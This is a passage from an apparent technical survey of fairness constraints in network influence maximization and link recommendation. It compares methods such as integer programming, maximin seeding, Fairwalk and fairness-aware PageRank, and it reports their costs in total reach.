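Farnadi and colleagues translate the problem into an integer program, a set of linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers, and solve it with commercial software. They toss the coins for every tie in advance, as in the method of Kempe and colleagues, and repeat this 100 times to get 100 samples. Each person i has a variable sᵢ, which is 1 for a seed and 0 otherwise. In each sample, the person also has a variable aᵢ between 0 and 1, which indicates whether they hear.

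One inequality per person and sample links the two. Take the six-person network, and suppose that only Ana's ties to Ben and Dee come up heads. Ben hears if Ana, Ben or Dee is a seed, so

a_Ben ≤ s_Ana + s_Ben + s_Dee.

Cal has no kept ties, so a_Cal ≤ s_Cal. The budget requires the s variables to add up to at most k, and the software maximizes the sum of the a variables. Each fairness constraint then takes only a few more lines:

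- For equality, the s variables in each group must add up to its proportional number, within the tolerance.
- For maximin, the software maximizes a new variable x that may not exceed any group's average a.
- For diversity, the a variables in each group must add up, on average over the samples, to at least its minimum.

This approach lets a planner combine constraints or invent new ones without designing an algorithm. The software also finds the best seeds for the sampled cascades. But the experiments used networks of 500 people, which already require 50,000 *a* variables with 100 samples. More samples improved the seeds but greatly increased the running time.

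The best seeds for 100 samples may not be the best in general. Farnadi and colleagues tested their seeds on 10,000 new cascades and found that they could violate the diversity constraints, although the software had enforced these strictly. Even so, their seeds reached more people and violated the constraints less than those of Tsang and colleagues.

Equity has a more serious problem. Becker and colleagues point out that the inequalities stop the software from counting people who do not hear, but nothing makes it count everyone who does. This is harmless without a fairness constraint, because counting more people raises the score. Under equity, the software can appear to satisfy the constraint by not counting some of the people who hear in the group that is ahead.

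In the six-person network with one seed, for example, Dee reaches 50 per cent of Ana's group and 37.5 per cent of Eve's, but the software can count only 37.5 per cent of Ana's group and report exact parity. Dee then has the highest counted total of any single seed. Dee is also the maximin choice, because with two separate groups and no tolerance, the counted total equals the lowest reach share times the number of people, so maximizing it is the same as solving maximin. Maximin and diversity don't have this loophole, since they only set minimums, and leaving people out of the count never helps to meet a minimum.

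Farnadi and colleagues' remedy is to require every variable a to be 0 or 1 and add a second inequality that forces it to 1 when the person hears. These changes make the program much harder to solve. Even without them, in tests by Becker and colleagues where each person was a separate group, the program took over a minute on random networks of 50 people and did not finish within half an hour on larger ones.

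### Networks with hundreds of thousands of people

For large networks, most of the computation goes into estimating reach, and the fastest methods work backwards from the person reached. They pick a person at random, toss a coin for each tie to decide whether to keep it, and collect everyone who has a chain of kept ties leading to that person. If the person is Eve and only the ties between Ana and Dee and between Dee and Eve come up heads, the collection is Ana, Dee and Eve. A set of seeds informs Eve in this outcome exactly when it includes at least one of the three. When this is repeated many times with people picked from one group, the fraction of collections that contain a seed estimates the group's reach share. The planner can reuse the same collections to compare every candidate.

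Rui and colleagues adapted this technique to welfare functions with α between 0 and 1. The greedy algorithm works on these functions, but raising an estimate to a power introduces an error. Suppose a group's true reach share is 25 per cent and α = 1/2, so its score is √0.25 = 0.5. If half of the estimates come out at 9 per cent and half at 41, they are right on average, but their square roots average only 0.47. Rui and colleagues avoid this by writing the power as a sum,

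u^α = 1 − α[(1 − u) + ((1 − α)/2)(1 − u)² + …],

because whole-number powers of 1 − u have estimates that are right on average.

The sum has infinitely many terms, so the method has to stop somewhere, and where it stops affects fairness. With α = 1/2 and only two terms, a group in which nobody hears scores 0.375 instead of zero. Reaching one more person there counts at most 1.5 times as much as reaching one more in a group that is almost fully reached. The complete function gives the first few people reached in a neglected group far more weight, so a short sum could undo much of the aversion to inequality that the planner chose.

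Rui and colleagues' method guarantees 63 per cent of the best welfare score, less a small error. This is weaker than guaranteeing 63 per cent of the best plan's reach. At α = 1/2, a plan that reaches only 40 per cent as many people in every group as the best plan still has 63 per cent of its score. On a network of 72,875 researchers in 1,352 groups, the method took 12 minutes to collect its samples and 18 seconds to choose the seeds. Choosing seeds without considering groups took 0.06 seconds. Rui and colleagues recommend their method mainly when there are few groups.

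For maximin, Rui and colleagues developed a two-step method. The first step makes a ranked list of k people for each group, using the greedy algorithm to find those who most increase that group's reach. The people on a list may belong to any group. The second step merges the lists in one of two ways.

Uniform selection takes the first person from each group's list, then the second, and so on. With m groups, each group gets at least the first 1/m of its list if the budget divides evenly. Because of diminishing returns, those seeds provide at least 1/m of the reach that the full list would. The lowest reach share is therefore at least about 63/m per cent of the best possible, however the groups connect, which is 32 per cent with two groups and 21 per cent with three.

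Greedy selection compares the next person on every list and takes whoever raises the lowest share most. If the groups have no connections to each other, it guarantees the full 63 per cent, because each seed then helps only one group and the algorithm keeps adding seeds to the group with the lowest share. The guarantee requires a sensible rule for choosing between people with equal scores. With three such groups, no first seed can raise the lowest share above zero, so an algorithm that always chose from the first list when scores were equal would never move to another list. When groups are connected, greedy selection has no guarantee, but it usually did better than uniform selection in the experiments. It also finds both central people in the network with Omar and Pia, because neither Omar nor Pia tops a list.

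Rui and colleagues compared greedy selection with a plain method that adds whoever raises the lowest share most and a method that solves a linear program at every step. The running times are for 50 seeds, except on the two larger networks where the linear-programming method was tried, where its runs used ten.

| Network | People | Plain method | Linear programming | Greedy selection from lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
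| Artificial Californian network | 500 | 4 seconds | 71 minutes | 1 second |
| Facebook users at one university, by gender | 8,900 | 20 minutes | No result after three days | 2 minutes |
| Gowalla, a location-sharing service | 196,600 | 49 minutes | 28 hours | 3 minutes |
| Twitch, a streaming service | 168,100 | 14 hours | No result | 45 minutes |

On the last three networks, where the groups were of similar size, the plain method did about as well as the new method for the worst-off group, and an algorithm that ignored groups did only a little worse. The new method's clearest advantage in quality was on two biological networks with a minority of 2 to 3 per cent, where the algorithm that ignored groups did badly.

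Cascades account for most of these running times. When Du and colleagues adapted the merged lists to their model, which has no cascades, the method took 1.6 seconds on the 1.63 million users of Pokec. Their own method took 21 seconds, but it can also check its answer. For a given split of the seeds, it finds the choices that would push the gap furthest in each group's favour. If the same group is ahead either way, no seeds with that split can close the gap. A similar calculation over all 8,161 permitted splits showed that no plan within the same limits could beat theirs on Pokec by more than 0.2 units of total benefit. A bound like this for a specific network is more useful to a planner than a worst-case guarantee, but it requires benefits that add up.

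### Ties, probabilities and group labels

All these methods start from a map of the network's ties, and errors in that map can matter because, as Farnadi and colleagues warn, a small change in a network can drastically alter the best seeds.

Researchers usually assume the spreading probabilities. Farnadi and colleagues, and Rui and colleagues in their work on maximin, set the chance that a person hears from any one contact to one divided by that person's number of contacts. Becker and colleagues drew the probabilities at random. Feng and colleagues learn from records of past cascades on social media, which show who posted something first and who passed it on. A neural network uses these records to estimate how likely each starter is to reach each participant, and the algorithm picks seeds from the estimates without simulating cascades. This method suits a platform with long records but not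 a drop-in centre, which has none, and it cannot choose people who have never started a cascade as seeds.

Group labels are often the hardest data to get. None of the five networks on which Rui and colleagues tested their welfare method records gender, race or any other demographic attribute. In four of them, the groups were departments in an email network, journals and conferences, video users' own clubs, and product categories. The fifth network, from the film site Flixster, had no groups, so they created 100 by sorting users by how easily others influence them.

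Researchers deal with missing labels in several ways, each with a drawback. Du and colleagues removed Pokec users who had not stated a gender, which also removes those users' ties and means that nobody checks whether they are reached. Feng and colleagues assigned attributes at random to users of the news site Digg. Random groups show no homophily, so the test leaves out the main cause of unequal reach. Becker and colleagues ran some of their tests on groups that an algorithm detected from the pattern of ties. These groups have dense ties by construction, so this approach is likely to miss people who are disadvantaged because they have few ties.

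Equality requires the least information about group membership. A planner needs to know the group of each person chosen and the overall size of each group, which a census or survey may provide. Statistical parity, maximin and diversity require a group label for everyone in the network.

A platform might guess the missing labels, for example from names or locations, but wrong guesses hide inequality. Suppose 200 of 1,000 users belong to a minority, and the news reaches 10 per cent of them and 30 per cent of the majority. If the guesses are right for 80 per cent of each group, the platform labels 320 people as minority members, and half of them are not. The apparent reach shares are 20 and 29 per cent, so the gap appears to be 9 points instead of 20. The platform can use probabilities instead of firm labels and still run the same algorithms, because this preserves diminishing returns. In this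 example, though, it shrinks the apparent gap further, to 5 points. If the platform learns the error rates from a survey, it can calculate the true shares, provided that wrong guesses are no more common among people who hear the news than among those who miss it.

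## What the constraints cost in total reach

A fairness constraint rules out some choices of seeds, and the best remaining choice may reach fewer people. Researchers call this loss the price of fairness. Tsang and colleagues divide the largest total reach without the constraint by the largest total reach with it, so a price of 1 means that no reach is lost. Rahmattalabi and colleagues give the loss as a percentage of the unconstrained reach. A ratio of r is a loss of 1 − 1/r, so a ratio of 1.4 is a loss of about 29 per cent.

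The network with five stars, ten isolated people and five seeds gives these prices:

| Constraint | Total reach | Ratio | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 1 | 0% |
| Equality or diversity | 19 | 1.18 | 16% |
| Maximin | 12 | 1.88 | 47% |
| Parity within 2.5 points | 11 | 2.05 | 51% |

The price of fairness counts everyone equally, so it doesn't show who gains and who loses. Under maximin, 13.5 fewer people in the stars hear the message, while three more isolated people hear it.

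In large networks nobody knows the largest possible total reach, so researchers compare fair plans with the results of the greedy algorithm or a faster variant of it. That benchmark can fall short of the true maximum, so the measured price of fairness can be below 1. The measured price also includes any errors by the algorithm that searches for fair seeds.

### Why the price has no upper limit

Tsang and colleagues prove that maximin can eliminate almost all of the total reach, using a network made up of a star and a separate pair. The star has a hub with ties to s people who have no other ties. The pair, Una and Vic, are tied only to each other. Vic is the only member of one group, everyone else is in the other, and the planner has one seed.

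Without a constraint, the planner seeds the hub and reaches 1 + ps people on average. Vic then has no chance of hearing, so the lowest reach share is zero. Only seeding Una or Vic gives both groups a chance. Una is the better choice because seeding her reaches 1 of the s + 2 people in the large group, while seeding Vic reaches p of them on average. Total reach is then 1 + p on average, and the price, which is the unconstrained reach divided by the constrained reach, is (1 + ps)/(1 + p). With p = 1/2, the price is 34 if the hub has 100 friends and 334 if it has 1,000.

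With a second seed, the planner can seed both the hub and Vic, which gives the highest possible minimum and the largest total reach, so the constraint no longer reduces reach. The proof therefore rules out a general guarantee, but it gives little indication of how much reach is lost in a network with a reasonable budget.

Becker and colleagues prove the same for parity, even when the planner may choose seeds by lottery. In their network of n people, half can hear only by being seeds, and one person in that half, if seeded, informs everyone in the other half. Each person counts as a group, and there is one seed. Seeding the well-connected person reaches n/2 + 1 people. Parity requires everyone to have the same chance of hearing, which is at most 2/n because n/2 people can hear only by being the one seed. Expected total reach is then at most two, so with 100 people parity reduces reach by a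 factor of at least 25.5.

This can happen even when the groups are large. Suppose one group is a star of 101 people, the other is 101 people without ties, p = 1/2 and there are two seeds. Seeding the hub and one isolated person reaches 52 people on average. Under exact parity, each group can have at most two people reached on average, because the isolated group can't have more than two. Parity therefore cuts total reach from 52 to at most 4, a factor of at least 13, and this factor grows with the size of the star. Maximin and diversity don't reduce total reach here, because both lead to seeding the hub and one isolated person.

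Tsang and colleagues say that the price of diversity has no limit either, but their proof for groups that do not overlap has a gap. It uses two groups of equal size, two seeds and a star with s people around the hub. The constraint rules out seeding the hub only if p is below 1/s, since otherwise the hub informs enough people to meet their group's minimum. But if p is below 1/s, the hub informs fewer than one person on average, so losing it reduces total reach only slightly and the price stays below 1.5. To get an unlimited price, the proof lets s grow while p stays fixed, but p then eventually exceeds 1/s and the constraint no longer rules out the hub.

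The price of diversity has a limit when groups do not overlap and each group's proportional share of seeds is a whole number. The planner can give each group the seeds that are best for it, and because of diminishing returns, a group with half of the seeds gets at least half of the reach it would have in the unconstrained plan. So with two equal groups, the price cannot exceed 2.

Rounding up removes that limit. Suppose Rosa, Sam and a hub form one group. Rosa has ties to Sam and to two people in the other group, and the hub has ties to 100 more people in the other group. Nobody else has any ties, p = 1/2 and there is one seed, so each group's proportional number of seeds rounds up to one. The minimum reach is then 1.5 people in Rosa's group and 1 in the other. Only seeding Rosa meets both minimums, and it reaches 2.5 people in total, while seeding the hub would reach 51. The constraint therefore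 cuts total reach by a factor of about 20, and this factor grows with the hub's number of ties.

### People who belong to two groups

Tsang and colleagues show that a single person who belongs to two groups can raise the price of fairness without limit, even though one seed can then count towards both groups. In their network with the hub, Gus and Hal, putting Gus in a second group forced the planner to seed him instead of the hub. With p = 0.1 and 20 friends around the hub, this raised the price of diversity from 1 to 2.7. With 200 friends, it would be 19.

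They state a similar result for maximin when p is just below one third, but it also holds for any p in a simpler network. One group consists of a star and Eli, who has no ties. The other consists of Dora, who also has no ties. No single seed can reach both groups, so the lowest reach share is always zero, and the planner maximizes total reach instead by seeding the hub. If Eli belongs to both groups, he is the only seed that reaches both, so maximin selects him and total reach falls from 1 + ps to 1.

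Both examples depend on having one seed. Tsang and colleagues used 15 seeds in the homeless-youth networks and grouped people by race and birth sex at the same time. The price of fairness was 1.07 for diversity and 1.13 for maximin.

### Two studies of the same networks

Tsang and colleagues examined each attribute separately in the four homeless-youth networks and found that the constraints reduced total reach by 5 to 13 per cent (a price of fairness of 1.05 to 1.15). Maximin reduced it more than diversity did.

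The price of fairness is low partly because every plan reaches at least its own 15 seeds, nearly a quarter of the 65-person network. If the greedy algorithm reached 22 people, for example, no plan with 15 seeds could have a price above about 1.5.

Tsang and colleagues found higher prices of fairness in the artificial Californian networks. Maximin's price was over 1.4 when they grouped people by region, a loss of more than 29 per cent of total reach, while the other prices were below 1.2. Farnadi and colleagues used the same networks and budget but found that maximin kept the most reach of their four constraints, and equality and equity kept the least. The two teams also disagree about how well diversity serves the least-reached group.

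One difference between the studies is that Farnadi and colleagues tested gender, age and ethnicity but not region, the only attribute for which Tsang and colleagues found a high price of fairness. In Farnadi and colleagues' tests, the price of fairness rose with the number of groups, from two genders to five ethnicities to seven age groups, but was at most about 1.2.

Tsang and colleagues also gave every tie the same spreading probability, while Farnadi and colleagues made it higher for people with fewer ties. In the second study, someone with a single friend is certain to hear once that friend does, instead of having a one-in-ten chance. Poorly connected people are therefore much easier to reach through others, so a planner can help the worst-off group with fewer seeds. This probably explains much of why maximin reduced total reach so little there.

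The two teams also enforced diversity differently. In the homeless-youth networks, the algorithm of Tsang and colleagues still had about 35 to 45 per cent of the greedy algorithm's shortfall against the diversity minimums, so its small loss of total reach is the loss from meeting the constraints only partly. Farnadi and colleagues required every minimum to be met in full on their 100 sampled cascades. Meeting a well-connected group's minimum can use seeds that would have done more for the worst-off group.

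An approximate algorithm can also lose reach that an exact one would keep. When Farnadi and colleagues ran both kinds on the maximin problem, their exact method did better for the least-reached gender without losing total reach. Their equity result is harder to interpret because their program, read literally, allows each group's count to be off by only a thousandth of a person on average. The result therefore shows little about how much reach would be lost under a reasonable tolerance.

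### How much of the price comes from the algorithm

Rahmattalabi and colleagues made a third comparison, on six other networks of homeless young people with 124 to 296 members each, grouped by race. They set p to 0.25. They used the algorithm of Tsang and colleagues for maximin and diversity, and the greedy algorithm for welfare functions, which they controlled with the inequality setting α. The table gives averages over the six networks for budgets of 5, 15 and 30. The gap is between the best-reached and least-reached groups.

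| Rule | Loss of total reach at 5 / 15 / 30 | Gap in points at 5 / 15 / 30 |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0 / 0 / 0% | 12.5 / 15.3 / 15.7 |
| Welfare function, α = 0 | 3.4 / 1.6 / 2.9% | 8.5 / 5.9 / 4.3 |
| Welfare function, α = −5 | 6.9 / 3.8 / 3.9% | 4.8 / 3.6 / 2.4 |
| Diversity | 14.4 / 14.6 / 12.7% | 8.2 / 7.6 / 8.2 |
| Maximin | 16.6 / 10.5 / 10.8% | 3.5 / 2.4 / 2.0 |

Diversity reduced total reach more than maximin did at every budget from 10 upwards, whereas Tsang and colleagues found the reverse with the same algorithm. At a budget of 30, maximin narrowed the gap by only 0.4 points more than the welfare function with α = −5 but lost nearly three times as much reach. This suggests that some of the loss comes from the algorithm rather than the constraint.

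Rui and colleagues show this more directly, because they ran several algorithms for the same constraint. On the artificial Californian networks, grouped by gender and with ten seeds, maximin reduced total reach by 13.2 per cent with the plain method and by 2.1 per cent with the linear-programming method. Reports of the price of fairness should therefore name the algorithm used.

### A town with 16 groups

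The largest loss of total reach in a realistic setting comes from a model of Sitka, a town of more than 8,000 people in Alaska where landslides are frequent. The aim was to train some residents to tell others how to prepare. Rahmattalabi and colleagues identified 5,940 people in 16 groups of 112 to 693, defined by age, political views and how long people had lived there. They considered training 2 to 10 per cent of these people, or about 120 to 590.

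Maximin reduced total reach by more than 40 per cent at small budgets, and the loss shrank as the budget grew. Welfare functions offered intermediate options. Depending on α, they reduced total reach by 5 per cent and left a gap of 26 points between groups, or reduced it by 36 per cent and left a gap of 4.

The team estimated the social ties in Sitka rather than mapping them. It interviewed 14 residents about which groups mix, converted the answers into tie probabilities between 0 and 0.1, checked these with several of the interviewees, and then generated random networks from the probabilities. The 40 per cent figure therefore depends on rough guesses about who knows whom, and a survey of actual friendships might have given a quite different figure.

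To find out what drives the loss in total reach, the researchers varied one feature at a time in smaller artificial networks. The first test used three groups of 100 members each. Any two members of the same group were friends with probability 0.06 in the first group and 0.03 in the second, while the probability in the third rose step by step from 0 to 0.06. The loss fell until the third group was about as well connected as the second, and then rose again. At first the third group was the worst off, and as its connections improved, helping it reduced total reach by less. After that the second group was the worst off, and more ties in the third widened the gap between them.

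In the second test, one of two groups grew from 100 to 900 members. The constraints reduced total reach by up to 25 per cent when the groups differed in connectedness, and by less than 4 per cent when they differed in size. However, the second test changed connectedness as well as size. Two members of the same group were friends with probability 0.005, so average friendships within the growing group rose from about 0.5 to 4.5. The loss was still small, possibly because the networks were so sparse that most of the people reached were the seeds themselves.

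### Recent results on larger networks

The comparisons by Rui and colleagues also cover networks with up to nearly 200,000 members. The table gives the percentage loss under maximin with 10 and 50 seeds, for their merged-list method and the plain method.

| Network and groups | Smallest group | Loss, merged lists | Loss, plain method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proteins, by category | 3.2% | 21.9 → 14.7% | 35.2 → 22.1% |
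| Enzymes, by category | 2.3% | 14.4 → 11.4% | 23.8 → 13.6% |
| Facebook users at Santa Cruz, staff and students | 10% | −0.4 → 1.7% | 6.5 → 1.6% |
| The same users, by gender | 45% | 0.3 → 0.3% | 0.1 → 0.0% |
| Twitch users, by age | 47% | 0.1 → 0.4% | 0.2 → 0.3% |

Fairness constraints barely reduced total reach in the social networks. The negative figure means that the fair seeds reached slightly more people than the benchmark's seeds. The two networks with large losses have a very small minority, but they are networks of molecules, so it is unclear how much they show about people. Rui and colleagues also used the spreading probabilities that make poorly connected people easy to reach, so the same networks might show larger losses with a fixed p.

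Parity shows a similar pattern in the Pokec network, where Du and colleagues closed the gap between men and women and kept 99 per cent of the total benefit. The loss was much larger when Becker and colleagues divided the artificial Californian networks into 15 groups by gender and region. The greedy algorithm reached 21 per cent of the population but left a gap of about 50 percentage points between groups. Lotteries that allowed no gap kept only 55 to 60 per cent of that reach, while those with a gap of 7 or 8 points kept 81 to 85 per cent.

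In Becker and colleagues' experiments, most of the inequality between groups could be removed with little loss of reach, but removing the last few points reduced reach much more. In a network of emails within a research institution, with 42 departments as groups, one of their lotteries cut the gap to a quarter of the greedy algorithm's with essentially no loss of reach. They measured these gaps before the draw, so a plan that is equally fair once the seeds are known would probably lose more reach.

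In *Fair Influence Maximization in Hypergraphs*, Abhelakh, Mao and Wang (2026) study networks in which a tie can join more than two people, such as everyone who answered the same question online. At each step, an informed person picks one of their ties at random and may inform anyone it joins. The method scores each candidate seed on total reach and on how far the share of each group reached is from the network average. It then adds the candidate closest to the ideal of the most reach and the least disparity. It picks the first seed for reach alone, because seeding someone who reaches nobody would minimise disparity.

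On seven networks of 242 to 1,234 members, this method kept 93 to 100 per cent of the reach of the best fast method, and 98 per cent on average. Its disparity was 24 per cent lower than that of the method that tended to reach the most people. The results are less impressive in the two school networks, where each seed reached only about 1.4 people including itself, so almost any choice of seeds would have kept most of the reach.

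Low reach also lowers measured disparity. In a network of people answering algebra questions, seeding those who belonged to the most sets gave the lowest disparity of any method but less than half the highest total reach. Disparity was low partly because so few people were reached, which is the levelling-down problem again.

### When a fairer choice reaches more people

A fairness constraint can never raise the largest possible total reach, since it only removes options. But planners rarely find that maximum, and many instead seed the best-connected people regardless of group. Fairer seeding can reach more people in total than this shortcut. Stoica, Han and Chaintreau (2020), in *Seeding Network Influence in Biased Networks and the Benefits of Diversity*, prove a condition under which it does, and they report that data from DBLP, a database of computer science publications, often meet it.

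The gain comes from diminishing returns, so it appears only when there are many seeds. In the simulated network that Stoica describes, parity seeding gained reach only when more than a fifth of the people were seeds. Diversity seeding, which also moves seeds to the minority within the same budget, reached more people than seeding that ignored groups once there were at least 9,118 seeds, or 17 per cent of the network. As the two groups became more equal in size, the threshold fell for diversity seeding but not for parity seeding.

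The gains mostly disappear against a stronger benchmark. When Rui and colleagues compared maximin with a near-optimal algorithm, the largest gain was the 0.4 per cent among Facebook users. A health programme that trains the people with the most friends may therefore gain both reach and fairness by changing its method, but one that already uses a good algorithm should expect to lose some reach if it adds a fairness constraint.

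### Evidence from the field

All of these estimates of lost reach come from simulated cascades, even where the network is real. None of the studies trained one group chosen under a fairness constraint and another chosen without one, then counted who heard the information from each.

Two field experiments come closest to measuring this loss of reach, but neither compared sites with a fairness constraint to sites without one. In the HIV trial by Wilder and colleagues, the choice of peer leaders mattered a great deal, which suggests that giving some of their places to other people could reduce reach considerably. In Mali, the choice of farmers made little difference to average knowledge of composting, so a fairer choice might not lower it much.

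A direct test would randomly assign drop-in centres to use seeds chosen with or without a constraint, then record which members of each group had heard the advice. It would have to be large, because the losses in the homeless-youth simulations were mostly between 2 and 17 per cent, and a difference of that size would have been hard to detect in the HIV trial, which had 713 participants in three arms.

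## The same constraints for recommended links, rankings and detected communities

A platform that suggests new contacts, ranks its users or sorts them into communities gives each person a place on someone's screen, a score or a label. People can gain or lose from these choices even though the platform picks no seeds and nothing spreads through the network. Researchers have adapted parity and equality to each of these tasks, and the results differ from those for spread, mainly because the platform usually has a fixed amount to distribute.

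### Sorting pairs of people

Link prediction estimates which two people without a tie are likely to form one, and platforms use it to recommend friends. Every recommendation involves two people, so Rahman, Surma and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwalk*, sort pairs instead of individuals. The pair type G_ij contains every pair in which a member of group i could be shown a member of group j. Two groups give four pair types, and three groups give nine. They then define three measures of bias, each of which is zero when recommendations are fair:

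- Statistical parity compares rates. P(G_ij) is the number of recommended pairs of a type divided by all pairs of that type, and the bias is Var(P(G_ij)), the variance of these rates across the types.
- Equality by group compares numbers. N(G_ij) is the number of recommended pairs of a type, and the bias is Var(N(G_ij)).
- Equality by user looks at each person's list. For group z, the bias is the difference between 1/|Z|, where |Z| is the number of groups, and the average fraction of a user's list that belongs to z.

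Suppose group A has 20 people, group B has five, and the platform makes 60 recommendations. Leave existing ties aside for the moment.

| Who sees whom | Possible pairs | Recommendations, equal rates | Recommendations, equal numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sees A | 380 | 38 | 15 |
| A sees B | 100 | 10 | 15 |
| B sees A | 100 | 10 | 15 |
| B sees B | 20 | 2 | 15 |

The third column satisfies statistical parity, because the rate is 10 per cent for every type, but the variance of the numbers is 187. The last column satisfies equality by group, but the rates range from 4 per cent for A seeing A to 75 per cent for B seeing B. Each person appears on an average of 2.4 other people's lists when the rates are equal, but when the numbers are equal the average is six for members of B and 1.5 for members of A. Equal numbers therefore favour small groups, as they do with seeds.

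Equality by user sets a target of one half for each group here, whatever the groups' sizes. With equal rates, members of B fill about 20 per cent of the average list, which matches their share of the population but leaves a bias of 0.3. The measure also fails to detect some echo chambers, although Rahman and colleagues designed it partly to counter them. If two groups are equally large and everyone sees only members of their own group, each group fills half of the average list and the bias is zero.

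None of the three measures accounts for whether the recommended people would want to know each other. Rahman and colleagues regard that as an advantage of statistical parity, because existing friendships are biased. Dong and colleagues describe an alternative, equality of opportunity, which requires the algorithm to find the same fraction of actual ties in every pair type. That keeps recommendations relevant but uses existing ties as the standard.

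### Fairwalk and separate thresholds

One common way to recommend friends, called node2vec, starts many random walks from each person. At each step, the walk moves to a randomly chosen friend of the current person. A neural network then gives each person a list of numbers, so that people who often appear close together in the walks have similar lists. The platform recommends people with similar lists to each other. Because of homophily, the walks mostly stay within one group.

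Fairwalk changes only how the walk chooses its next step. It first picks a group at random from those represented among the current person's friends, then picks a friend from that group. If someone has nine friends in A and one in B, an ordinary walk moves to the friend in B with probability 1/10, while Fairwalk does so with probability 1/2. A walk still cannot step into B from someone with no friends there, so Fairwalk cannot connect two groups that have no ties between them. Nor does it simply favour the minority, since a walk at a member of B with most friends in B and the rest in A moves to A half the time.

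Rahman and colleagues tested Fairwalk on Instagram users in Los Angeles and London, using software to guess gender and race from profile pictures. In Los Angeles, Fairwalk cut the variance of recommendation rates by 61 per cent for gender and 68 per cent for race. The variance of the numbers of recommendations fell less, by 36 and 23 per cent. Recommendations between groups became more common and those within groups less common.

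Whether the user-level results show an improvement depends on the target. People whom the software classed as African made up 21.9 per cent of the Los Angeles network. The reported bias figures imply that they filled 21.8 per cent of the average list under node2vec and 27.9 per cent under Fairwalk. Fairwalk therefore brought their share closer to the target of one third for each of three races, but further from their share of the network. Mazzoni, Failla and Rossetti use the proportional standard in *FairNet*, where a person's neighbourhood is fair when its mix of groups resembles that of the whole network.

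Fairwalk also predicted real friendships less accurately than node2vec at every number of recommendations tested. Rahman and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the method no longer amplifies the network's original bias. But recommending strangers at random would also lower accuracy, so the drop alone is not evidence of fairness.

A simpler remedy keeps the scores and changes the threshold for recommending a link. Many recommenders score a pair by the friends they have in common, and people in different groups tend to share fewer. Saxena and colleagues illustrate this with a Dutch school class of 17 girls and nine boys. They removed about a tenth of the ties and scored the missing pairs, and the ties between girls and boys scored lower than those within each gender. A single threshold would miss most of the ties between girls and boys. They describe a method that uses one threshold for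 pairs within a group and another for pairs between groups. They report that it predicted ties better than the nine methods they compared it with, and that the gain was largest for ties between groups.

That method sets its thresholds for accuracy, but a platform could also set them so that the same fraction of pairs passes in each category. This would give parity between ties within groups and ties between groups, the version of parity that much of the research on links has used.

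### How parity between pairs can hide harm

Parity of this kind puts all within-group pairs into one category and does not separate A's pairs from B's. The network of 25 people has 400 possible pairs within groups and 200 between them, so a platform with 60 recommendations achieves parity by making 40 within groups and 20 between them. It can make all 40 within A and never recommend one member of B to another. The rate is still 10 per cent in both categories, so the measured bias is zero.

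Mattos, Lina and Silva (2025), in *Breaking the Dyadic Barrier*, found this problem in practice. They compared the 100 top-ranked pairs from a range of fair methods on six networks, including samples of Facebook and Pokec. Several methods had a small gap between the two categories but still gave one pair type far more places than its share of existing ties, and another type fewer.

Requiring equal rates for all pair types, as Rahman and colleagues do, closes this loophole but leaves another, because rates ignore order and people pay most attention to the top of a list. A standard assumption is that attention to place k is proportional to 1/log₂(k + 1), so the tenth place gets 29 per cent as much as the first. If a list has five pairs from A, three from B and two mixed pairs, and B's pairs take the last three places, they fill 30 per cent of the list but get only 20 per cent of the attention.

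Mattos and colleagues therefore use a measure that follows the list downwards. For each k, it compares the mix of pair types in the first k places, π̂_k, with a target mix π:

NDKL = (1/Z) Σ_k D(π̂_k ‖ π)/log₂(k + 1).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two mixes are identical and grows as they become more different, and Z makes the weights add up to one. To keep this measure low, Mattos and colleagues train a separate predictor for each pair type. They then fill the list one position at a time, taking the best remaining pair from whichever type brings the mix closest to the target.

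Oldenburg, de Kam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness in Link Prediction Beyond Demographic Parity*, repeated the study and confirmed that category parity can hide unequal exposure. They also found errors in the original code, which calculated the target mix from the groups of individuals instead of pairs. After they corrected it, the new method still had the lowest or joint lowest NDKL on every network, but by a smaller margin. The original study had reported that an older re-ranking method made almost no correct predictions on several networks. In the repeat, that method was as accurate as the new one, and its NDKL was at most 0.02 higher. The evidence for measuring each pair type separately is therefore stronger than the evidence for this algorithm.

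Its target is also open to dispute. Mattos and colleagues take π from the existing ties. If the network of 25 people has 40 ties within A, five between the groups and five within B, the target for 60 recommendations is 48 within A, six between the groups and six within B. Equal rates would put 20 between the groups. Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge that such a target stops the algorithm from amplifying a bias but does not correct one. On the Facebook network, 44 per cent of ties are within one gender and 14 per cent are within the other, and a recommender that met the target perfectly would preserve that difference.

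### Fair PageRank

PageRank, which Google's founders developed to rank web pages, scores people by a random walk. At each step, the walk follows a random link with probability 0.85 and otherwise jumps to someone chosen at random from the whole network. A person's score is the long-run fraction of steps the walk spends on them, so the scores add up to 1.

*Fairness-Aware PageRank* (Tsioutsiouliklis, Pitoura and colleagues, 2020) defines PageRank as φ-fair if a protected group's scores add up to a chosen share φ of the total. Setting φ to the group's share of the population corresponds to equity in spread. A planner can also choose a higher φ as a form of affirmative action.

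They change the walk in two ways. The first keeps the links but changes where the jumps land, so that the walk restarts more often from people whose links lead to the protected group. The group's total score is then an average of the totals it would have if the walk always restarted from one particular person, weighted by how often the walk jumps to each. An average cannot exceed its largest term, so some targets are out of reach, and others can be reached only by restarting from a handful of people.

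The other way is to make every step fair. Suppose φ is 1/2 and someone has links to one member of the protected group and four other people. The walk can move to the protected neighbour with probability 1/2 and to each of the others with probability 1/8. Or it can move to each of the five neighbours with probability 1/8 and use the remaining 3/8 to go to members of the protected group elsewhere in the network. Both options end the step in the protected group with probability 1/2. If the walk's random jumps also land in the group with probability φ, then every step does, so the group's total score is φ.

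Changing the steps can also make individual users' rankings fairer. Platforms often rank people separately for each user, by a walk that always restarts from that user. These rankings can be unbalanced even when the overall ranking is not. In a network of 92 books on American politics, linked when the same customers bought them, left-wing books were 47 per cent of the total and had 46 per cent of the overall score. But most walks that restarted from a left-wing book gave left-wing books at least 80 per cent of the score, while most walks that restarted from other books gave them less than 20 per cent. Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues prove that every user's own ranking is fair, leaving out the score that comes only from restarting, if and only if every step is fair.

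A group can receive a fair share of the total score and still have few members near the top of the ranking. In a network of 13,015 computer scientists linked by joint papers, women were 17 per cent of the authors and had 16 per cent of the score, yet the highest-ranked woman came 22nd. Raising φ to 0.3 by altering the jumps put one woman in the top ten, while making the steps fair by favouring neighbours put five women there. The first method is designed to stay closer to the original scores, and it spreads the extra score thinly over many people, which leaves the order at the top nearly unchanged.

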